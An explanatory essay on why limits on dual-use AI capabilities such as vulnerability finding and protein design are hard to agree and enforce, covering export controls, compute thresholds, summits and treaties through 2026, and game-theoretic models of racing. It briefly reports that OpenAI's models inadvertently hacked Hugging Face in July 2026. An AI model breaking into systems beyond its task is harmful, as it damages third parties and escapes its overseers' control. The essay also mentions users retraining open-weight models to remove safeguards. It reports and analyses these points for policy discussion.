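# Why limits on dual-use AI capabilities are hard to agree and enforce, and how industry influence shapes national rules

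## What is a dual-use AI capability, and at what points can a rule limit it?

A dual-use AI capability is something an AI model can do that can be used for both legitimate and harmful purposes. A model that finds flaws in software helps people repair it or break into it. A model that designs proteins may speed up the search for a medicine or help someone make a toxin. Since 2023, many governments have expressed concern about such capabilities, but they have not agreed on any binding international limits. Individual countries have written their own rules, and AI companies have pushed for some of them and against others.

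### From listed goods to abilities

The term "dual use" comes from export control, where it describes items with both civilian and military applications. Under export control, a government requires a licence before certain goods, software or technology go abroad. Many industrial states coordinate their lists of controlled items through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 members according to *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 brief from the think tank Centre for Future Generations. The arrangement's *Control Lists* page includes Russia among the members but not China. Listing an item does not ban it, and the arrangement has no legal force of its own. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) explains that each member applies the controls through its domestic law.

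Some fields use a wider definition. According to the Centre for Future Generations, US policy on pathogen research also counts threats to public health, crops and the environment. The wider definition suits AI better, because hacking a hospital's computers does harm without being military.

Most entries on the export control lists define an item by something measurable. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) covers, for example, filament winding machines that coordinate their motions in three or more axes. Such a machine can wind a gas tank or a rocket casing, and an inspector can count the axes. Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, pointed out that these controls assume governments know whom to direct them against, can control the movement of a technology across borders, and can define the items to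 be controlled.

The definition soon caused problems for software. In 2013, after the Arab Spring had revealed that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with Western tools, Britain and France persuaded the other members to add "intrusion software" to the control list. The term covered code that evades monitoring or defeats protective measures in order to extract data or run outside instructions. The controls applied to the toolkits that work with such code and to the technology for developing it. When the US Commerce Department proposed its own version in 2015, Hinck recounts, security companies such as Symantec and FireEye objected that it covered legitimate products. Defensive programs also hook into a system and modify its code, and researchers who report a flaw often write a working attack to prove the flaw is real. The department withdrew the proposal. In December 2017 the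 members exempted technology for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response". Those exemptions depend on the technology's purpose, because the technical description had not separated attackers' tools from defenders'.

A general-purpose AI model fits the lists even less well. The Wassenaar entry covers software "specially designed or modified" to generate or deliver intrusion software. A general-purpose chatbot is not specially designed for that, though it may do it well. In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations surveyed the main multilateral frameworks and found that none explicitly classed advanced AI models as dual-use. The 2023 US executive order on AI used the phrase "dual-use foundation models", but the EU AI Act does not.

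The label "dual-use" is more useful for a particular ability than for a whole model, because every capable model is dual-use. Testers can measure a particular ability, and a developer can restrict it while selling the rest of the model. OpenAI planned something close to this in September 2026. It announced a broad release of its Astra model but would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, because the model had reached a "critical" threshold in that field, Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

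### One skill in software security

A developer cannot simply remove an ability from a model, though, as software security shows. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, but they told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They are also strengthening their models' safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that should stop a model from helping with harmful tasks) to keep both commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

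The same skill can protect software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic described how its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, shared components that other programs build on. Ordinary testing shows that a program behaved properly on the inputs tried, while formal verification proves that it will behave properly, in some stated respect, on every input within the proof's scope. The proofs ran to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

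Those bugs would have been valuable to an attacker. Finding a flaw takes much the same work whether the finder then writes a patch or an exploit, so a ban on the ability to find flaws would prevent repairs as well as attacks.

Even the cryptographic discoveries have a defensive use. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and they now plan to move to newer standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Both companies have a commercial interest in continuing the research, but their argument matches how cryptographers have long worked, trusting a system because many people have tried and failed to break it. How much defenders gain depends on who finds a flaw first and how long repairs take. Replacing a cryptographic standard across the internet takes years, and an attacker may need only one flaw.

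Chan notes in *AI risks from non-state actors* that AI design tools in biology could speed up the discovery of treatments but could also help a malicious group engineer a pathogen.

### The chain from chips to use

A government can place a rule at any step in developing and using an AI capability. A company obtains chips, trains a model on them, stores the trained model and gives people access to it, and those people then use it.

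**Chips.** Training a frontier model, one that is among the most capable of its time, takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. A rule can require chip companies to obtain a licence before exporting them, as the United States has done for sales to China since October 2022. It could also require cloud companies, which rent out computing time, to identify their customers. Chips are physical objects, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, considers them easier to trace than data, algorithms or models. But an export licence controls where a chip goes and does little to control what runs on it afterwards. A developer who cannot buy chips may also rent them in another country. Some proposals call for chips that report their location or can be shut down remotely, but the think tank found in 2024 that existing chips had no such features.

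Rules on **training** apply to the developer. They can require it to notify a regulator, test its model for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and guard against theft. They do not reach developers abroad unless those developers also sell into the country. A dangerous ability may also exist inside a company for some time before a rule tied to the market applies. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reproduce, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The models that found the cryptographic weaknesses were unreleased.

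**Weights.** Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run it. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers and people use it over the internet, so the provider can watch for misuse, add a filter or close an account. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download, run and alter the weights. Researchers and small companies can then inspect the model, adapt it and keep it private, but the developer loses control of every copy, and a user can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards.

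A rule at this point could order companies to secure their weights, or require a licence before they publish or export them. But as Koonin (2026) stresses in *Regulating AI Development*, people can copy weight files in seconds and send them across the world. Publishing weights for anyone to download would probably also exempt them from Wassenaar export controls, which do not cover software "in the public domain". The EU is stricter in one respect. It exempts free and open-source models from some transparency duties, but not if they are classed as posing systemic risk.

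**Access.** Rules on access apply to the provider of a hosted model. They can require the provider to verify customers, refuse certain requests, monitor for misuse and reserve the riskiest abilities for vetted users. OpenAI's plan for Astra was a voluntary version of these limits. The dispute over intrusion software also arises here, because the provider has to judge from a request whether a security tester or a thief wrote it. A stricter filter blocks more attackers but also more defenders. A user refused by one provider can also try another, or download an open-weight model. Chan calls the search for the least restrictive system "safety arbitrage".

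**Use.** Rules at this last point apply to the people and organisations that use a model. The law can set conditions for AI in medical diagnosis or lending, and it can punish a person who breaks into a network. It is harder to enforce against attackers who are abroad or cannot be identified. Sometimes there is no malicious user. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

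A government that regulates AI chips deals with few companies but can hardly tell a good purpose from a bad one. The purpose is easier to see closer to the point of use, but there are vastly more people to supervise and the harm may already have happened.

### What a compute threshold measures

A rule on training has to specify which models it covers, preferably before anyone has tested them. Lawmakers have often relied on a compute threshold, a quantity of training computation above which the rule applies. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. For language models a common rule of thumb is:

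training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens takes roughly 10^25 operations.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is classed as posing systemic risk. Providers of such models must test, report and secure them. Several US texts set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, including the 2023 executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in 2026.

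The attraction is practical. Developers can estimate the number fairly easily, and a high threshold spares small firms. The European Commission nevertheless calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and there are several ways for the two to come apart:

- Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less computation. The AI Act provides for the Commission to amend the thresholds as this happens.
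- A large amount of computation can produce a narrow model. The Commission's own example is a system that only transcribes speech, trained with 10^24 operations. That is above the 10^23 at which the Commission normally begins to regard a language model as general-purpose, yet the system is not one.
- A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, a process called distillation, and obtain much of its ability cheaply. The Commission's answer, as Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reports, is to count the original model's computation too. That works only if the regulator can find out which model was the original.
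- Ability can grow after training. A model below the threshold may still pose systemic risk, the European Commission acknowledges, through its reach or through scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

A more basic limitation is that the amount of compute used to train a model does not show whether it is good at breaking ciphers or designing toxins. The EU therefore treats its compute threshold as a presumption. A provider may contest the classification, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold. Compute is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine, but it does not replace the examination.

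### Regulating use and regulating development

Koonin, a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, distinguishes between two kinds of regulation that people tend to merge when they talk about "regulating AI". The first governs how people within a country use AI, in hiring, lending, medicine or policing, which he considers workable and already under way. The second tries to govern the development of more capable models, which he describes as a global activity that no jurisdiction can constrain alone. This distinction matters for dual-use abilities because a country could regulate every use of AI within its borders and still be attacked by someone abroad using a model from a third country.

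Koonin describes AI development as spread over dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions, which fits the field as a whole better than the frontier. Chan notes that American and Chinese laboratories build the vast majority of the top models, and the most powerful computing clusters are concentrated in the same two countries. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, which trail by some months. A limit on the most advanced capabilities would therefore depend at first on two governments and a fairly small number of companies, if each side could check what the other was doing. A limit that bound only the leaders would last roughly until the others caught up.

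## What have governments agreed about AI so far, and what did they leave out?

Governments have produced about a dozen international texts on AI since November 2023. Most are declarations of principle, and the one full treaty deals with human rights rather than what models can do. None of the texts bans building a model with a particular dual-use capability. Any limit on frontier models would depend first on the United States and China, and both have signed some of these texts, though not always the same ones.

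### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration together with the EU. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, two of the main dual-use fields. They promised to study the risks together and encouraged developers to test their models, but set no limits.

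The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closer than any other to setting a limit. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to define, in time for the following summit, the thresholds at which AI risks would be severe without safeguards. China did not sign that statement. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, separately promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. But each company chose its own thresholds, judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, and faced no penalty for breaking the promise.

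The governments never produced their thresholds. France hosted the next summit in Paris in February 2025 and focused it on investment, access and sustainability. About 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a closing statement that contained no thresholds. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The US vice president, JD Vance, had warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A stronger text might have persuaded Britain to sign, but it was unlikely to persuade the United States.

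In February 2026, the United States, Britain and China endorsed the declaration from India's summit in New Delhi, along with more than 80 other countries and organisations. The declaration mostly concerns access to AI, skills and economic benefits. At the summit, the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration because it is voluntary.

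The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has moved in a similar direction. Its Hiroshima AI Process, begun in 2023, includes a voluntary scheme in which developers report how they manage risks. Ministers updated the scheme in May 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the leaders met at Évian in June, they had lunch with AI executives and adopted nine declarations, including one on child safety online, but none of their texts mentioned the Hiroshima process.

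### The treaty and its optional clause for companies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention requires states that ratify it to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU, Britain and the United States, then under President Biden, were among the first to sign, but China took no part.

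Negotiators softened the rules for private companies in the Council of Europe's AI treaty. The first public draft, from January 2023, covered AI systems built and used by either public bodies or private companies. The United States, which took part as an observer, wanted the treaty to bind public bodies only, while the European Commission wanted companies covered. Under the compromise in Article 3, a state must apply the treaty to its own authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts", but it may choose between applying the treaty's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures".

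Since private companies build nearly all frontier models, this choice determines how much the treaty affects them. The same article lets a state exempt activities that protect its national security, and leaves out national defence altogether. These exceptions exclude many of the uses that make dual-use capabilities dangerous. Each state must consider for itself whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban. States report on their progress to a conference of the parties, which has no inspectors.

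### The United Nations, Shanghai and Washington

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on non-military AI and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss it. The United States objected to the panel. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN member states along with companies, researchers and civil society. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

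The scientific panel, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report at the Dialogue. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. It also warned that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's work, so the Dialogue had no proposed rule to accept or reject.

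In consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions, only governments put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computing power, skills and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, the last meeting under its current mandate.

China is setting up its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. The United States has its own grouping, Pax Silica, based on a non-binding declaration about supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. The declaration had 24 signatories by the summer. At the Pax Silica summit in June, the United States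 and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Both groupings deal mainly with which countries get the technology and who supplies it.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026

An agreement between the United States and China could do more than any of these declarations. Officials from the two governments held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

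Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026 produced two commitments on AI. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed on a communication channel for incidents. The next exchange was to take place by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on an AI hotline in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the visit, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

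The Chinese government published its own text, with much the same content but a different name for the technology. The White House announced that Xi had agreed to President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese version still refers to an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which compares the two texts.

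Neither text commits the two governments to give up or restrict any capability, and neither sets a test that a model must pass or a threshold that would trigger a pause. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the hotline, or what each side would tell the other. It is hard to tell, for example, whether the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July would have justified using it. Public statements in mid-November still did not explain who would staff the hotline or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

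People close to the Chinese negotiators acknowledged the gaps, telling Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short in September and that the two sides would discuss specifics in November. The account's commentary, published on Wallstreetcn as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed what remained to be settled: what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents a government must report and how quickly, and what happens if it fails to do so. It also called for more countries to have a voice.

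A hotline could still keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The summit also produced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) considered these small steps worthwhile, although the summit brought no major breakthrough.

### Did the November dialogue take place?

It is unclear whether the dialogue met as a separate body. When a reporter asked on 8 October when it would first meet, China's foreign ministry referred the question to another department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 10 November Bessent said the coming meeting between Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and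 competition* (2026).

The leaders met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The Chinese state account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention a session of the dialogue. Five days later, the caption to Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November. The promised exchange may have been the leaders' own conversation. Yonhap, the South Korean news agency, had suggested in September that this was what the White House meant.

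Accounts of the conversation differ on what Trump and Xi agreed. Trump said they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Bessent went further the next day, telling CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions and that a human must always be involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account says Xi called for more coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention a military commitment.

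If Bessent is right, the two countries have widened their 2024 understanding from nuclear weapons to major military operations. That would restrict how armed forces use AI, but either country could still develop a model that can break into power grids and have a human order its use. Neither country has published a definition of a "major" operation or a way to check whether a human gave the order.

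The only joint text from Shenzhen, which Russia's president Vladimir Putin also joined, has four points: UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear risk. AI does not appear in the full wording, given in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies.

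### Military AI and autonomous weapons

States have discussed military AI in two separate settings. One is a series of conferences on responsible military AI. At the third, in La Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the organisers asked countries to sign a non-binding pledge to keep military AI under human oversight, assess its risks and test it rigorously. Fewer than half of the participating countries signed, and the United States and China did not, according to Hayadan's *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements*, which summarises an article by the legal scholar Mark Tsagas. Support had shrunk since the previous conference, in Seoul in 2024, whose text the United States had endorsed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, blamed a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would gain from mutual restraint but fears that the other will cheat.

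The other setting is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for 13 years. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision each time. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a legally binding ban by 2026 on those that work without human control. The members' expert group received a weaker mandate that year, to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be legally binding.

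On 21 November 2026 the members agreed to start developing international rules and gave the experts two years to write them, but again left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that the United States had proposed a five-year path towards a non-binding agreement, and that Russia had also resisted binding rules. The decision is still progress, because the members had previously only discussed what such rules might contain.

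### Two appeals in November 2026

On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an initiative of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. France and Canada were among the countries, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The companies that signed have an interest in showing that voluntary measures can work, and "where appropriate" lets them argue about when a test is due.

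On 23 November, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). No government is bound to respond, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, long before the deadline.

### The agreements compared

| Agreement | Parties | Notable absentees | Binding? | Limits a capability? | Compliance checks? |
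|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Russia | No | No | No |
| Seoul statement and company commitments, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU; 16 companies | China, from the governments' statement | No | Only at thresholds the companies choose | No outside check |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Signatories include the EU, Britain and the US | China, Russia | Yes, for states that ratify | No | States report to a conference |
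| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | US, Britain | No | No | No |
| La Coruña pledge, February 2026 | Fewer than half of the countries attending | US, China | No | No | No |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the US and China | No leading AI power | No | No | No |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Open to all 193 UN members | None, though the US opposed the panel | No | No | No |
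| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 countries | US | Founding agreement only | No | None announced |
| Trump-Xi agreement, September 2026 | US, China | All others | No | No | No |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six countries, ten companies | US, China, Google, Meta | No | No | Outside testing "where appropriate" |
| Geneva decision on autonomous weapons, 21 November 2026 | Members of the conventional weapons treaty | No leading AI power | Undecided | Not yet | Undecided |

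### How consensus weakens a text

Many international bodies decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no participant objects. Suppose nine states want a binding ban and a tenth will accept nothing beyond further talks. The nine can have further talks or no text, and they usually accept the talks. When nearly 200 states negotiate, each clause has to satisfy whichever government likes it least. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes the danger as negotiating "to the lowest common denominator" and notes that critics made the same complaint about the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

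Diplomats rarely delete a disputed clause if they can make it harmless instead. They can add a qualifier, like "other appropriate measures" in the Council of Europe treaty; narrow the scope, as the UN did when it excluded military matters from its panel and Dialogue; or postpone the hardest question, as in Geneva. Each method lets governments that wanted a strong rule and governments that wanted none accept the same text.

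Governments can avoid a veto by voting in the UN General Assembly. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 for new consultations on autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against, while the Geneva talks could not agree on the legal form of a text. But such resolutions do not bind states, and a treaty binds only those that join it, so a majority can outvote the United States or China without changing what either of them builds.

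The procedure explains only part of the weakness. The six governments behind the Paris Call did not have to satisfy Washington or Beijing, yet they set no common limit. In September, Trump and Xi needed only each other's agreement, and neither government's published text contains a limit.

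## Why do states that fear the same danger refuse to limit themselves?

Officials in Washington and Beijing have both warned about advanced AI, but a government that fears a technology may decide to get it first. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has said that somebody could use biological data to produce something "10 times worse than Covid". He has also said that it would be "game over" if the United States did not win in AI, as the historian Niall Ferguson recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026). AsiaOne reported that after the Shenzhen meeting in November, Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official could fear the same things and conclude that China must catch up.

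Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain how two such governments can end up in a race that both would rather avoid.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two states must each choose whether to limit a dangerous AI capability or race to develop it, without knowing the other's choice. The invented numbers below represent how much each state values each outcome, after accounting for the danger.

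| | B limits itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits itself** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If B limits itself, A gets 3 by limiting itself too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by limiting itself and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Signing an agreement does not help by itself, because each state would still do better by breaking it.

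This is the prisoner's dilemma that the Dutch defence minister blamed for the weak support at La Coruña. It can arise even when neither state is aggressive or unaware of the danger.

### When restraint is the better reply

Now change two of the numbers. Lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, perhaps because a state that races may lose control of what it builds, and raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 4. Game theorists call the result an assurance game. The best reply to restraint is now restraint, but the best reply to racing is still racing, so each state has to guess what the other will do. If A thinks B will limit itself with probability *p*, its expected payoffs are:

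- limiting itself: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- racing: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

A state does at least as well by limiting itself as by racing when 4*p* ≥ 1 + 2*p*, that is, when *p*, the probability that the other state limits itself, is at least one half. Two states that both prefer mutual restraint to winning will therefore still race if each thinks the other will probably race. Reassurance can work here, since a state will limit itself once *p* rises above one half. It can't work in the prisoner's dilemma, because a state that is certain of the other's restraint still races and collects 4.

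Part of the dispute over AI limits is about which of these games states are in, and small differences in judgement can change the answer. If racing alone in the earlier prisoner's dilemma carries a chance *q* of a disaster that the racer values at −36, the lone racer's expected payoff is 4(1 − *q*) − 36*q*, or 4 − 40*q*. That falls to 3, the value of mutual restraint, when *q* reaches 2.5%. A government that puts the risk at 1% will therefore want to race against a restrained rival, and one that puts it at 5% will not.

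The game may also differ from one capability to another. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains if a terrorist group uses a model to design a pathogen, so limits on that kind of help look like an assurance game. A model that can break into the other side's power grid gives an advantage to whoever has it, so limits on that capability look more like the prisoner's dilemma.

### How the chance of detection changes the choice

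States in a prisoner's dilemma can still keep an agreement if they have some chance of catching each other cheating. Return to the original payoffs, and suppose that when one state detects a cheat, it starts racing too. The cheat then gets 1 instead of 4. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating yields:

4(1 − *d*) + 1*d* = 4 − 3*d*

Complying yields 3 and cheating yields 4 − 3*d*, so a state gains nothing by cheating once *d* reaches one third. Inspectors would therefore not have to catch every violation. The threat to resume racing is also believable, because a state that has been cheated gets 1 by racing and 0 by continuing to hold back.

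The one-third threshold depends on the invented payoffs, but the way it moves is informative:

| Assumption | Cheating yields | Compliance yields | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 4 − 3*d* | 3 | 33% |
| A lone lead is worth 10 | 10 − 9*d* | 3 | 78% |
| Mutual restraint is worth only 2 | 4 − 3*d* | 2 | 67% |
| Detection comes late, and the cheat still ends up with 2 | 4 − 2*d* | 3 | 50% |

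How often outsiders could detect a violation depends on how much of AI development they can see. The model also assumes that a state will react when it catches the other cheating, which governments have not always done.

### Military advantage and forgone benefits

An agreement is harder to sustain when a state can gain more by racing ahead while others hold back, and the largest gain may be military. Koonin lists intelligence collection, cyber operations, autonomous systems, planning and logistics among the areas where a country at the AI frontier would be ahead. A state that accepts limits while its adversary does not gives up security as well as income. Koonin expects states to be more tempted to cheat as AI becomes more decisive in war.

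People disagree about how decisive AI will be. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon considers the extreme case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. He argues that even AGI would not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear arsenal in a first strike, because the attacker could not rehearse the strike under real conditions and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems from networks. If he is right, the United States and China would go on deterring each other whoever led in AI, and a lead would be worth less than many people assume.

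But leaders act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, warns that a state might attack because it wrongly thought its rival was close to a disarming capability. Similarly, Niall Ferguson thinks press reports almost certainly exaggerate the part AI played in the war in Iran, but almost certainly frighten America's adversaries.

Restraint would also deprive a state's own citizens of AI's benefits. Most states that gave up nuclear weapons gave up something few of their citizens would have used, but Koonin points out that a state that gave up AI development would forgo faster drug discovery, better diagnosis, higher crop yields and better weather forecasts. Companies that profit from AI lobby against limits, but in his account oncologists, farmers and teachers would oppose limits too. He doubts that any government could resist such a broad group for long.

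This argument is strongest against a halt to all AI development. A limit on one dangerous ability would leave doctors with their current diagnostic tools and many future ones. Limits are harder to justify for abilities like finding flaws in software, because some flaws would then go unrepaired. Koonin himself accepts narrow agreements where the harm is severe and the benefits are few, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons.

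Public opinion is also less friendly to AI than his list of beneficiaries suggests. Ferguson cites a poll in which 76% of Americans said AI needed regulation. Koonin replies that the public mostly objects to how people use AI, for example in policing or hiring, and not to the United States staying at the frontier. A poll question about "regulation" can't show which of them is right.

### Unequal costs and unequal fears

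The simple model gives both states the same payoffs, but an agreement would place different burdens on the United States and China. Chatham House describes the result as deadlock. In its view, the United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, has no incentive to bind them by treaty when it could regulate them by domestic law, and China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to model weights and training processes. This account of US incentives seems incomplete. A domestic law would not restrain Chinese laboratories, so a US government that fears Chinese models does have something to gain from a treaty.

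If two states agree on a ceiling above the level either has reached, the leader could lose its lead, because the other can catch up while the leader waits. If they freeze development where it stands, the state that is behind agrees to stay behind. When Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times.

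Koonin sees a second inequality, in how easily outsiders could tell whether a country was complying. They could observe this in a democracy with open research and independent courts, but not in an authoritarian state with secret programmes, where compliance would in effect be optional. An agreement might therefore restrain only the states that its supporters worried about least.

The two leaders also differ in how much danger they see. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has taken a more measured tone. In Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). Xi's speech there also called AI an engine of growth and urged wider adoption, so the contrast is easy to overstate.

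Chatham House attributes part of the disagreement to how governments get their evidence. AI companies run most of the tests of what their models can do, and they have commercial reasons to keep some results private. Few governments can check the results themselves. The think tank suspects that serious international rules may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become worse than cooperating. In the model's terms, a crisis would raise everyone's estimate of *q* at once, but the hacking of Hugging Face was evidently not large enough to do that.

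### Why smaller states do not force the issue

Smaller states would suffer from a disaster without leading the race, but many find it hard to press the United States and China for limits because they depend on one or the other for AI technology. A government that is asking Washington for chips, for example, is in a weak position to demand that Washington slow down. According to Chatham House, governments in the Global South often prioritize access to computing power, data and infrastructure over making their own rules, and middle powers have become less interested in strict governance because they worry about being left behind.

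An agreement could in principle offer states access to AI models in return for restraint. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) describes a discouraging precedent, the Atoms for Peace programme. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953 to share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes, but some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. Access to a hosted AI model would be easier to withdraw than a reactor, but model weights would be no easier to take back.

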